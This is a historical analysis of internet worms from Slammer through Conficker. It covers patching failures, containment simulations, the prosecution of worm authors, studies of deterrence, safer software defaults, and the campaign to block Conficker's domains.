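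Slammer left even fewer clues to its author. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the code contained no signature, comments or variable names, and that nobody had located the first infected machine. The researchers' network telescopes covered only about one address in 16,000, too few to show where the outbreak began. Much of the code came from an example that David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw, had presented at a security conference. He estimated that this saved the author about 20 minutes. Writing the rest required decent but unremarkable skill, which did little to narrow the search.

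British police had more success that summer with a worm called Leaves, which gave an intruder access to infected home computers. The NIPC issued an advisory about it on 23 June 2001, and exactly a month later, after a joint investigation with the FBI, police in Britain arrested a 24-year-old man. Wiser does not explain how they found him. But a person who returns to use infected machines gives investigators more chances to trace him than someone who releases a worm and has no further contact with it. The threat of prison is therefore weakest against authors who want nothing from the machines they infect. Slammer's author faced a smaller risk of arrest than Smith or de Guzman had, even though Smith had gone to prison the year before.

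### Why administrators had not patched SQL Server

Microsoft had labelled the patch for Slammer's flaw critical. One administrator wrote that his team had updated every server within 72 hours of the patch's release, and he had no sympathy for colleagues who had not. Panko agreed that leaving important databases unpatched for six months was professionally unacceptable, but he also documented how hard Microsoft had made patching.

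The July patch required manual changes and installed only on servers that already had an earlier package of updates. A second patch in October included the same repair but also required much manual work, and it could undo the July repair unless the administrator chose a particular option. Microsoft released an easier version on 17 January 2003, but the outbreak came eight days later, when many firms were probably still testing it.

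It was sensible to test patches before installing them. In December 2002 Microsoft had released a patch for a different product, Windows NT, that could crash the computers it was meant to protect, and the company did not withdraw it until February. The head of one web design firm said he was usually better off "playing Russian roulette with the hackers" than installing patches. That may have been a reasonable bet if he considered only his own servers. But an infected server also clogged the networks of people who had patched, and he did not have to pay for that disruption.

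Other owners did not know they had anything to patch, because MSDE came inside other software and was on many ordinary desktop computers. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on his company's network were vulnerable. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected desktop computers still congested its network. Microsoft also had trouble keeping up with patches, and Slammer hit its internal network hard.

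### What stopped the traffic

Administrators reduced Slammer's traffic by filtering it. Each packet carries a port number that indicates which service it is for, and Slammer's packets all went to port 1434. Within an hour many networks had set their routers and firewalls to discard packets sent to that port. Few essential services used it, so the filters did little harm. Code Red had used port 80, which carries ordinary web traffic, so blocking that port across the internet would have shut down the web along with the worm.

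But filtering began too late to limit the number of infected machines, because Slammer had already reached nearly all of them. *Inside the Slammer Worm* argues that if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, defenders might have needed hours or days to recognise the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

Restarting a server removed Slammer, as it had removed Code Red, but the server would probably catch the worm again within minutes unless the owner installed the patch before reconnecting it. Some owners never took both steps. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a contributor to a network operators' mailing list wrote that administrators had completely eradicated the Morris worm but that Code Red and Slammer "stick around", and that internet providers treated them as a capacity planning issue.

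### Was patching enough?

Moore and colleagues concluded from Code Red that defenders needed techniques other than patching. The delays in patching support their conclusion. Most infected machines remained vulnerable for sixteen days after the outbreak, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. When Slammer struck, at least 75,000 machines were still open to it despite six months' notice.

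Still, both patches worked, and the worms spread through machines whose owners had not installed them. Partial patching also delays a fast worm less than a slow one. If owners had patched half the servers that Slammer infected, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 17 seconds, and it would have reached the other half in a little over four minutes. About 37,000 fewer machines would have been infected, but the two extra minutes would not have given anyone else time to react. Against Code Red, patching the same share of machines would have added about ten hours.

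The evidence is therefore strongest against relying on each owner to notice a warning and act on it. Automatic updates, firewalls that are on by default, and software that does not start a web server without telling the user would all avoid that problem. CAIDA's researchers studied a different remedy most closely, which was to stop the worm inside the network.

### How fast automatic containment would have to be

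In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy making ten attempts per second. They compared blacklisting, which discards all traffic from addresses known to be infected, with content filtering, which discards any packet containing a recognisable piece of the worm's code. In the most favourable case, every network took part and received each alert at the same moment. They counted a defence as successful if, in 95 out of 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within a day.

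Blacklisting succeeded only if the system reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, a copy making ten tries per second infects a new one about every 20 minutes. If the system is slower than that, each infected machine infects at least one other, on average, before it is blocked, and the outbreak keeps growing. Content filtering allowed two hours because one alert is enough to block every copy. A worm that rewrote its own code each time it spread would remove this advantage.

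The real Code Red was somewhat slower than the simulated one. A *K* of 1.8 per hour means one victim per infected machine every 33 minutes, so defenders in July 2001 might have had a little more time. Faster worms leave far less. At 100 tries per second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries per second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. Slammer was roughly comparable to this last case, since 4,000 tries per second against 75,000 machines produce the same *K* as about 830 tries per second against 360,000.

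The researchers then simulated content filtering by only some networks. They placed the machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet's routes from 19 July 2001 and assumed a two-hour reaction time. When three-quarters of the networks at the edge of the internet filtered their customers' traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the largest internet providers was far more effective because they also carry traffic between other networks. When the 40 largest filtered all the traffic passing through them, infections stayed below 5%.

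In the simulation, the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 infection attempts per second, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread through the rest. The simulation models a simplified internet and one kind of worm, but most of the simplifications favour the defenders. The simulated defence system detects every infection, never blocks the wrong traffic and distributes its alerts without delay.

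A real system would also need an operator, and Panko considered a permanently staffed centre that could order routers worldwide to block traffic within seconds. He thought this power would endanger civil liberties, and warned that attackers who impersonated the centre could do far more damage than Slammer had. Until someone solved these problems, he regarded patching as the only feasible defence, even though Slammer's victims had still been unpatched after six months.

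## Arrests, rewards and safer defaults, 2003 to 2008

Fast network worms seem to have become rarer after 2004. Code Red and Nimda spread in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, and Sasser in 2004. Zotob caused a smaller outbreak in August 2005, and then no scanning worm made headlines around the world until Conficker in November 2008.

That list covers only famous outbreaks and omits malware that spread in the same way under another name. In January 2005 a program crippled the network of Northwest Hospital in Seattle by scanning for vulnerable machines and copying itself to them. *Successes and Failures Apprehending Malware Authors* (Pompon, 2010), a paper by a security consultant who had helped the hospital, reports that an FBI agent watched the program's controllers for just over two weeks and found 355,497 infected computers, close to the total of about 359,000 for Code Red. Prosecutors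 called the Seattle program a botnet, but it was also a worm. Self-copying malware was still spreading, even if conspicuous outbreaks were less common.

Punishment may have frightened people who wrote fast worms, better security may have left them fewer machines to infect, or they may have found that quiet infections earned more money.

### Blaster, Mydoom, Sasser and Zotob

Blaster began to spread on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The flaw was in a part of Windows that ran on ordinary home computers, so Blaster could reach far more machines than Slammer. Computer Crime Research Center (2005) reposted an estimate of over 9.5 million infections without giving its source. Police never charged anyone with writing the original worm.

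Agents arrested Jeffrey Lee Parson, an 18-year-old from Minnesota, on 29 August 2003, 17 days after he released Blaster.B, a modified copy of the Blaster worm. He had added a back door to the worm and planted it on about fifty computers he had already hijacked, from which it spread by itself. The infected machines then attacked a Microsoft website. In *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested for Developing and Releasing B Variant* (2003), the Department of Justice credited Microsoft with helping to identify him and asked the public for information about the people behind the other versions.

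Parson faced up to ten years in prison. His plea bargain reduced the range to between 18 and 37 months, and prosecutors asked for 37, according to Virus Bulletin's *Minimum sentence for Blaster author* (2005). The judge sentenced him to 18 months. She cited his history of mental illness, his parents' failure to supervise him and his age, since he had turned 18 only three weeks before releasing the worm, according to the Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005). SC Magazine's *Blaster writer won't have to pay restitution* reported that Microsoft later agreed to accept 225 more hours of community service in place of about $500,000 in restitution.

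A senior Justice Department official said Parson's sentence showed that people who release worms "will be found and appropriately punished". But the government attributed only about 48,000 infections to Parson's variant, half a percent of the number estimated for the original Blaster worm. The other person sentenced over a worm that exploited the same flaw as Blaster was 14 years old. He had used the machines he infected to shut down Microsoft's main website for about four hours, according to the Department of Justice's *Juvenile Sentenced for Releasing Worm That Attacked Microsoft Web Site* (2005).

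Mydoom appeared in late January 2004, five months after Parson's arrest, and spread by email. Within days it had infected about 20% of email in the United States, according to a news summary on OODA Loop. Matthew Yarbrough, a former federal prosecutor, said in the same summary that it was "damn near impossible" to catch authors who did not brag. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the author of one Mydoom variant, but nobody collected the reward or faced charges.

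A reward did help catch Sven Jaschan, a German teenager. His Sasser worm struck on 1 May 2004 and infected as many as 18 million computers in less than a week, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005). Sayer's *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced* (2005) instead reports hundreds of thousands. German police arrested him about a week after the outbreak began. Some of his friends had given his name to Microsoft in the hope of a reward, according to Virus Bulletin's *Jaschan walks free* (2005).

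Microsoft created its reward programme in November 2003. It paid only informants who had taken no part in the crime, and only if their information led to an arrest and a conviction, according to iTnews' *Microsoft rewards Sasser informants*. The programme made its first payment in July 2005, when two Sasser informants shared $250,000. A bounty makes punishment more certain by giving a malware author's friends a reason to report him, but it works only if someone knows who he is and is willing to tell. InformationWeek doubted in *Informants Reap Rewards For Sasser Conviction* that bounties would work as well once professional criminals replaced amateurs.

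Because Jaschan had written Sasser at 17, a court tried him as a minor. Tech Monitor reported that the court gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and 30 hours of community service, and found that he had wanted recognition, not money. By then he was working for an antivirus company, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sasser worm author avoids prison*. His worms had kept spreading after his arrest. On the day he was sentenced, another of them, Netsky.P, ranked fourth in the security company F-Secure's virus statistics, almost 16 months after its release.

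Farid Essebar released Zotob from Morocco five weeks after Jaschan's sentence. Moroccan police arrested him within about two weeks, with technical help from Microsoft and the FBI. A Moroccan court sentenced him to two years and an accomplice to one. Police in Turkey arrested a third suspect. Pompon calls the case a rare success, since investigations abroad usually took longer and often ran into inadequate laws or a lack of technical skill. The FBI did not need to extradite Essebar because Morocco could convict him itself, whereas the Philippines had been unable to convict ILOVEYOU's author.

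### How many authors received a punishment?

The table covers the worms of 1999 to 2009 that feature most in this history. It lists Blaster.B separately because Parson did not write the original Blaster.

| Worm | First outbreak | Did police find the author? | Time to arrest | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | March 1999 | Yes | 6 days | 20 months in prison |
| ILOVEYOU | May 2000 | Yes, but prosecutors dismissed the charges | 4 days, for another man | None |
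| Anna Kournikova | February 2001 | Yes, he surrendered | 2 days | 150 hours of community service |
| Code Red | July 2001 | No | None | None |
| Slammer | January 2003 | No | None | None |
| Blaster (original) | August 2003 | No | None | None |
| Blaster.B | August 2003 | Yes | 17 days | 18 months in prison |
| Mydoom | January 2004 | No | None | None |
| Sasser | May 2004 | Yes | About a week | 21 months, suspended |
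| Zotob | August 2005 | Yes | About two weeks | 24 months in prison |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Not by the end of 2009 | None | None |

Courts punished the writers of five of these eleven worms (45%) and imprisoned the writers of three (27%). The share punished depends on which worms count as major. Adding CodeRedII, Nimda and Sobig.F (a widespread email worm of August 2003) lowers it to 36%, because nobody faced charges over any of the three.

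The three prison sentences total 62 months, which gives an expected sentence of less than six months for each of the eleven worms, or between four and five months if the three extra worms are included. An author could not have known this risk in advance, but it was not negligible. The risk was much lower for malware in general. In *Case study*, a summary of his paper, Pompon writes that most malware authors operated with impunity.

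Police found some suspects within three weeks, but in most of the other cases they never found one. Even an arrest within days could come too late to limit the damage. Sasser had done most of its spreading by the time police arrested Jaschan.

### What happened after a victim called the FBI

Pompon also collected about forty prosecutions, mostly American, from the Morris worm to 2010. On average, 14 months passed between the crime and the arrest, another nine before trial and six more before sentencing. Of the defendants whose cases went to court, 94% pleaded guilty. The average prison term was 17 months, although about a quarter of those sentenced received no prison time. These figures cover only cases with a suspect, so they don't measure how likely police were to catch an offender.

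Given the high rate of guilty pleas, conviction after arrest was close to certain, but most offenders were never arrested, often because nobody reported the crime. The FBI's Seattle office received fewer than two dozen malware complaints a year, although Seattle ranked among the ten worst American cities for cybercrime. Companies feared bad publicity, and some destroyed the evidence. One bank fired an employee whose computer contained hacking tools, but its help desk had erased the hard drive before anyone copied it.

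The hospital case shows how much work a successful investigation took. Agent David Farquhar arrived on the day the hospital called and watched an infected computer connect to its command server. The company that ran the server's domain gave him an email address and the internet address from which someone had opened the account. He traced the internet address to a free dial-up provider, whose records pointed to telephone numbers in California and Texas. But he could not prove from a telephone number who had been using the computer. PayPal records gave him names and home addresses, and agents searched three homes in November 2005, ten months after the first call. Christopher Maxwell, the only adult among the suspects, received 37 months in prison.

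By 2010 tracing an attack took six subpoenas on average, because internet companies had divided their services among subcontractors. A typical organisation kept its logs for about 90 days, so the records could disappear before an investigator found the right company. Investigators had traced Blaster.B much faster, partly because Microsoft, its main target, cooperated, and partly because the FBI and the Secret Service had teams ready to fly out immediately. Michael Levin, a former Secret Service agent, told Pompon that this level of commitment depended on the "significance of the case".

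Fame therefore made authors easier to catch, and the prosecutions of 2003 to 2005 probably made the risk of being caught look higher than it was. Experts quoted in IT World Canada's *Policing the virus writers* expected the arrests to discourage casual authors but have little effect on hardened criminals, especially overseas.

### Did attacks fall after arrests?

Png and Wang (2007), in *The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers*, tested deterrence with a method economists use to measure how company news affects a share price. The method forecasts what the price would have been without the news and compares that with the actual price. Png and Wang used it to measure how attacks changed after 49 press reports of arrests, trials and sentences in eight countries. One report, from 29 January 2005, matches Parson's sentencing.

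Png and Wang took their attack counts from the Internet Storm Center, which collects firewall and intrusion-detector records covering more than 500,000 internet addresses. For each report, they used unemployment and newly published vulnerabilities to forecast the number of attacks from the country concerned. They then compared the forecast with the actual count from seven days before the report to seven days after it. They included the earlier days in case the news had leaked or reached the papers late.

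Attacks were 36% below the forecast on average, ranging from 10% in the United States to 85% in Spain. But this average weights every country equally, so two reports from Spain count as much as 17 from the United States. If each report counts equally, attacks were about 26% below the forecast.

The effect also faded in five of the eight countries, where the total shortfall became smaller when Png and Wang extended the window by a week. Attacks in those countries must therefore have exceeded the forecast in the added week. The excess offset about two-fifths of the earlier shortfall in the United States and about 70% in South Korea. Some attackers may have waited, or the forecasts may have been poor. The shortfall grew in Spain and the Netherlands, and Png and Wang had no good explanation for the difference.

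A year later, *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (Png, Wang and Wang, 2008) expanded the sample to 192 reports and 15 countries. It used a regression to estimate how attacks from a country changed around reports of enforcement at home and in the United States, controlling for unemployment, the number of internet users and published vulnerabilities. Attacks from a country fell by about 1% after enforcement at home, a change too small to distinguish from zero. After enforcement in the United States, attacks from other countries rose by 14%.

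Displacement could explain both results. Suppose someone controls 1,000 infected computers in the United States and 1,000 in China. After reading about an arrest, he stops using the American machines and hijacks 1,000 in South Korea. Attacks from the United States fall to zero, but the worldwide total does not change. A study that measured attacks from each country separately would find a strong deterrent effect, even though the attacker had only switched to computers in another country.

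The change in method also affects the estimate. When Png and colleagues repeated a version of the earlier analysis on nine countries, they found an average fall of 12%, a third of the original 36%, in the United States, Britain, Italy and Sweden, and no clear effect in the other five. Domestic deterrence may therefore have been real but modest, and concentrated where police were most active.

The evidence for displacement also has weaknesses. There were 73 American reports, and the 15-day windows around them cover about two-thirds of the study's two and a half years, so the regression mostly compared busy periods for American prosecutors with quiet ones. Any other difference between those periods, such as a large outbreak abroad, could have produced some of the 14%. The effect also shrank by about half when Png and colleagues looked only at the week after each report. They suggest that news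 of an arrest spread before the press reported it, but attacks may have risen first.

Neither study can show much about the number of worms. The Internet Storm Center counted hostile traffic by the location of the computer that sent it, and one successful worm can generate more traffic than thousands of separate intrusions. News of Jaschan's arrest didn't slow the copies of Sasser that were already spreading. If attacks really fell by a third within days, most of the drop must have come from people who controlled their machines directly. Png and colleagues say their results may not apply to teenagers who attack out of curiosity or for the approval of their peers, a description that fits Jaschan fairly well. Their list of events seems to include his sentence, since it records a German prison sentence on 9 July 2005, the day after the court gave him a suspended one.

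Guitton compared the number of businesses under attack in France, Germany and Britain from 2003 to 2010 with police results and press coverage. Attacks were more common when more of the coverage suggested that hackers were hard to identify, and he concluded that better attribution can deter. But he estimated the number of attacks from business surveys and used fitted curves to fill in missing years. His British figures rise by exactly 114,290 every year, so they cannot show how attackers responded to events in a particular year. His 46 court cases are better evidence of how offenders behaved. Only 13% involved a deliberate attempt to avoid identification, which suggests that most of these offenders had given little thought to being traced.

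### Firewalls, updates and routers

Fear of prison was probably not the main reason for the decline, because between Zotob and Conficker no scanning worm caused an outbreak like Blaster's, even from places where the police could do little. There were many such places. Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure said in InternetNews' *Cyber Criminals Prove Elusive* that investigators sighed when a trail led to Romania, Belarus or Lithuania, and that offenders deliberately routed their traffic through six to eight countries. Axios' *Law enforcement zeroes in on malware operators* (2025) reports that arrests were still rare twenty years later because many offenders lived where they could not be extradited.

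Hardening can explain this because it works the same way wherever the author lives. Windows XP originally shipped with its firewall off. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned it on. The firewall discards messages from outside unless the computer requested them. Web browsing still works because the user's computer makes the first contact, but a worm's scan gets no answer, even from an unpatched machine. The update also limited a computer to ten unanswered connection attempts at a time, a version of the speed limit that researchers had proposed to slow worms.

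Automatic updates shortened the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Slammer's victims had had six months to install a patch before the worm appeared, Blaster's had 26 days, Sasser's had 17 and Zotob's had less than a week. An administrator who installed patches once a month would have been protected against Slammer but not Zotob. Service Pack 2 prompted users to let Windows download and install patches automatically, so that they no longer had to hear about a patch to be protected.

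Home routers blocked scans, although people bought them to share one internet connection among several computers. The router has the only public address, and it normally discards an unexpected message because it has no record of which computer should receive it. Many internet providers also blocked the ports that Blaster and Sasser used, which home customers rarely needed for connections outside their home network.

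In August 2004 the Internet Storm Center put the average "survival time" of an unpatched Windows computer at about 20 minutes. This was the average time between attacks on a given address, so a computer would not necessarily be infected that quickly. Downloading patches to a new computer could easily take longer than 20 minutes, and the firewall protected it in the meantime.

Even partial hardening could make a difference. The worm in the earlier example, with 100,000 vulnerable machines and a doubling time of 41 minutes, infects its first 10,000 in a little over nine hours. If firewalls, routers and filters hide 90% of the vulnerable machines, the doubling time rises to almost seven hours. The worm then needs three and a half days to infect 5,000 machines, which would give providers and antivirus companies days to respond, and it can never infect more than 10,000.

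Zotob came close to a direct test of safer defaults. The flaw it exploited was present in both Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but a stranger could exploit it over the network only on Windows 2000. On XP the attacker first needed a valid account. Zotob therefore spread mainly in organisations that still used Windows 2000, while most home users were safe. The worm's author and the threat of punishment were the same in both cases. The difference in exposure came from Microsoft's design rather than police action, although the comparison isn't perfect because offices and homes also differ in how they connect their computers.

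Png and colleagues also found an indirect sign of hardening. Attacks increased with the number of published vulnerabilities, most strongly for the least serious ones. The researchers suggest that software makers and users had fixed serious flaws more diligently, leaving attackers to use the minor ones. However, the study used the same vulnerability figures for every country, so the result could also reflect some other trend over time.

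These defences had clear gaps. Firewalls didn't stop email worms, because users fetched the messages themselves, and new ones such as Sober and Mytob still spread widely in 2005. Firewalls also gave less protection inside an organisation, where computers usually had to accept connections from each other. The program at Northwest Hospital used the same flaw as Sasser, nine months after Microsoft had patched it, and infected more than 150 computers. Intensive-care terminals lost their connections, and the computer-controlled operating-room doors locked. When technicians cleaned a machine and reconnected it, other infected machines reinfected it.

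### The money in quiet infections

Maxwell and his two teenage partners made money from the botnet that hit the hospital. Advertising companies paid software makers for every computer on which their adware was installed, and the three installed it on hijacked machines and claimed the fees. The botnet also clicked on advertisements to inflate their websites' traffic. Their PayPal account held nearly $100,000 in adware earnings.

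A business like this gives the author a reason to avoid a sudden outbreak. Jaschan wanted recognition, and the computers Sasser crashed helped him get it. Maxwell earned money only while the machines stayed infected and their owners noticed nothing. Someone had set his program to pause for zero minutes between scans, and the traffic from its continuous scanning brought down the hospital's network. Pompon thinks the setting was probably a mistake and that a stealthier botnet might have survived.

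The same change could have made deterrence easier, since people who want money have more reason to weigh risks than people who want admiration. It did give investigators better evidence. FBI agents told Pompon that they solved almost all malware cases by following payments, and that a money trail helped show a court that the defendant wasn't a "joyriding kid". Sentences also rose. Jeanson Ancheta, whose botnet contained half a million computers, was sentenced to five years in prison in 2006, three times the sentence given to Melissa's author.

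Longer sentences did not stop this kind of offender. Pompon's table includes about twenty people accused of malware crimes committed in 2005 or later, after courts had begun to imprison worm authors. Most of these crimes involved botnets or fraud. The table cannot show whether such crimes became more common, because the FBI also added investigators in those years.

The turn to profit explains why malware authors stopped seeking attention better than it explains why nobody else took their place. Not every teenager who wanted fame had turned to making money by 2005. But by then, firewalls and routers would have shielded many home computers from a scanning worm written for fame, while someone who wanted money could still infect machines through email or inside a poorly patched network. Hardening and profit therefore pushed authors in the same direction, and because both changes came within about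 two years, the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

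## Conficker and the campaign to block its domains, 2008 to 2015

Conficker appeared in November 2008. It scanned for vulnerable machines as Sasser had done, but like a botnet built for profit, it stayed inconspicuous, using little of a computer's power or bandwidth until it received commands. Most estimates put the number of infected machines at more than five million, and Tom Gaffney of F-Secure put the peak at 15 million. The people who fought Conficker concentrated on cutting those machines off from the worm's author.

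### What the patch could and could not stop

Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly update schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. The flaw let an attacker run code on Windows 2000 or XP without a password. Conficker appeared 29 days later, on 21 November, so its victims had slightly more time to install the patch than Blaster's had.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives an early measurement of the outbreak. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed a network telescope run by SRI International, a research institute, and most of them carried older malware. By nine the next morning, 115,000 an hour were doing so. The number had doubled at least every three hours, growing much more slowly than Code Red had but far faster than most owners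 install patches.

The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. If the flaw had been Conficker's only way in, the other 70% would have been immune, and the worm's doubling time would have more than tripled. But version B, which appeared on 29 December, could also infect fully patched machines. It tried passwords such as "123456" on shared network folders, and it copied itself to USB drives, which could start it automatically on the next computer.

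USB drives also carried the worm past firewalls. It infected computers at the British Ministry of Defence and in the French and German armed forces. Some people saved their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer, and then reinfected it by plugging the drive back in.

Conficker turned off automatic Windows updates on the machines it infected and blocked access to antivirus companies' websites. Microsoft issued a removal tool in January 2009, but infected machines were the least likely to receive it. Many owners of counterfeit copies of Windows also avoided updates, although Microsoft offered them security patches.

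### How infected machines found their controller

Earlier botnets usually took orders from a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders could shut down. Conficker used domain generation, which produces new names every day:

1. Each infected machine puts the date into a formula in the worm's code and gets a list of 250 random-looking domain names.
2. The author uses the same formula, so he knows the list for any future day.
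3. He registers one of the names and puts a file with new code or orders on a server there.
4. The infected machines try the names on the list, find the one that works and download the file.

Defenders who have a copy of the worm can extract the formula and calculate the same lists. But they have to register or block all 250 names each day, which is more than 91,000 a year, while the worm's author needs to register only one.

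A defender who registers a domain name can direct it to a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic from infected machines in place of their controller. The sinkhole records the address of every machine that contacts it, but defenders could not use it to make Conficker delete itself, because the worm accepted only files with a digital signature, and presumably only the author had the secret key needed to make one. Version B's encryption used the MD6 function, which researchers had published only two and a half months earlier, so the author was evidently following their work.

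Blocking domain names could also be expensive. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the names used by the spam botnet Srizbi. FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks, and the botnet's controllers regained control. At a hypothetical $10 per name, blocking 250 names a day would cost over $900,000 a year, while the malware's author would pay $10 each time he wanted to send an order.

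### The Conficker Working Group

By late January 2009, the company Support Intelligence was using its own money to register 500 domain names a day, enough to cover a list of 250 for each of the worm's two versions. It asked for help from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system. Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, describes the response in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010).

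On 3 February ICANN's managers met in Atlanta with security researchers, the FBI and three companies. The companies ran the registries (the master lists of names) for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, the five top-level domains that version A used. They agreed to block the worm's names, and ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Version B had added three more top-level domains, including China's .cn, and the Chinese registry soon agreed to block the worm's names too. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that the Chinese registry took over already registered names without first checking who owned them.

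The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February. Its members included Microsoft, Symantec, F-Secure, AOL and the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets. Several members were commercial rivals, so the group stored the sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, which they all regarded as neutral. Volunteers with other jobs did much of the daily work.

They also had to investigate collisions, where the worm's formula produced a domain name that somebody already owned. Southwest Airlines owned a name on the list for 13 March, and millions of infected machines contacting it might have slowed or disabled the airline's website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. The group had a few legitimate websites shut down by mistake, but it appears to have restored them all promptly.

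No law or court had given the group this power. It relied on willing registries, whereas later takedowns often used court-ordered seizures. Police forces from several countries followed its mailing lists but did not formally contribute. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it funded SRI's analysis of the worm.

### From 250 names a day to 50,000

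The author responded within weeks. Version B++ appeared in mid-February and could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. Version C followed around the end of the month. (These are the Working Group's letters. Microsoft calls B++ "C" and C "D".) From 1 April, machines infected with version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries.

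If the defenders failed to block one name in 10,000, they would miss about one every 40 days at 250 names a day, but five every day at 50,000. Piscitello concluded that blocking does not scale, because the worm's author could add names and registries much more easily than the defenders could deal with them.

The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach infected machines. Each C machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single registered name would reach about 1% of the machines in a day. He would have had to register about 69 names to reach half of them.

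During March, ICANN contacted more than 100 national registries, each of which would have to block an average of about 450 names a day. Some of its contact details were wrong, and one registry accused ICANN of making threats. Most agreed to help, but a few said that blocking the names would violate their country's rules, and some refused to act without a court order. Piscitello points out that waiting even one day for a court could defeat the response, because the list of names changed every day.

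The group also made mistakes with the shorter lists. In March it failed to block at least two names, which the author used to upgrade more machines to version C. He upgraded nearly a million in all. On 19 March, one member wrote, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c".

Newspapers and television warned of a disaster on 1 April, but nothing happened. About a week later, the author sent out version E without using the domains, because C machines could find each other by scanning the internet and pass signed files directly. This peer-to-peer network had no central server or domain for defenders to seize. Some members of the group had already suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to waste their time.

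Version E installed a separate spam program called Waledac and a fake antivirus product that urged users to pay for protection. Version E removed itself on 3 May but left version C in place, which suggested that the author had rented out the botnet for a month. The Rendon Group knew of no later update.

### What the Working Group achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. All but one considered the effort at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. They said its greatest achievement was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They said its greatest failure was not cleaning the infected machines, and one member called that part of the work an "absolute failure".

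Members of the Conficker Working Group were judging their own work, and several admitted that a determined author would have found an unblocked domain. Conficker's author does not seem to have tried very hard after March 2009. The best evidence that blocking worked is a comparison between versions. In April, the author could reach machines running version C through their peer-to-peer network, and used them to sell fake antivirus software. Several million machines still running versions A and B, which depended mainly on the blocked domains, received no new instructions. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the author had written version E specifically to update C.

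Keeping the author out of infected computers did not remove the worm from them. In late 2009, versions A and B were still active at about six million internet addresses, which might have represented five to thirteen million computers. The group had to keep blocking domain names for as long as those computers were infected, but some national registries stopped blocking the names used by version C.

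Some of the Conficker Working Group's attempts to reach users were ingenious. One member made a web page that worked like an eye chart, displaying images from security websites. Conficker blocked those sites, so if images were missing, the computer was probably infected. Two large South Korean web portals used a version of the page. But several members thought the group should have contacted internet providers more systematically from the start.

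### Did national clean-up programmes help?

The sinkholes kept recording infected machines for years, so researchers could measure how quickly owners cleaned them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Because Conficker's author had abandoned it, the infection numbers mostly reflected what owners and internet providers did.

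Changing internet addresses inflated the counts, as they had for Code Red, and did so more in some countries than in others. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep the same one for months. The researchers therefore counted the addresses active in an average hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. They excluded India, where many customers shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the counts had long unexplained gaps.

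In most countries the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. It then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If *H* is the number at the peak and *t* is the number of weeks since then:

infected machines = *H* · e^(−γ*t*)

In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year (a decay rate γ of 0.009 per week), halving about every 77 weeks. The fall was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study appeared.

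Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes to clean up botnets. These programmes typically collected the addresses of infected machines and passed them to internet providers, which could notify their customers. Germany's also offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found that the programmes had no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how many machines it infected or how quickly it declined. The difference in decay rates between countries with and without a programme had a *p*-value of 0.54, which means that a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time if the programmes had no effect.

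With so few programmes, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Germany's programme opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's work on Conficker had happened earlier. Some providers may have ignored the worm because its author no longer controlled it. The researchers thought this was a mistake, because a machine with Conficker was open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

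Differences between countries mattered more than the programmes. After adjusting for how many people used Windows XP and Vista, two measures explained 78% of the variation in peak infection: software piracy and the development of a country's computing and communications. At equal levels of development, countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per user of these systems as countries with low piracy. Low development was associated with 2.2 times as many infections as high development. These are correlations, but piracy plausibly increased infections, because users of pirated Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy.

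The remaining victims were also hard to reach. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than others to replace or upgrade them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Finland, which had combined notification with clean-up since 2005, had consistently low infection rates, although its wealth and low rate of software piracy may explain part of that.

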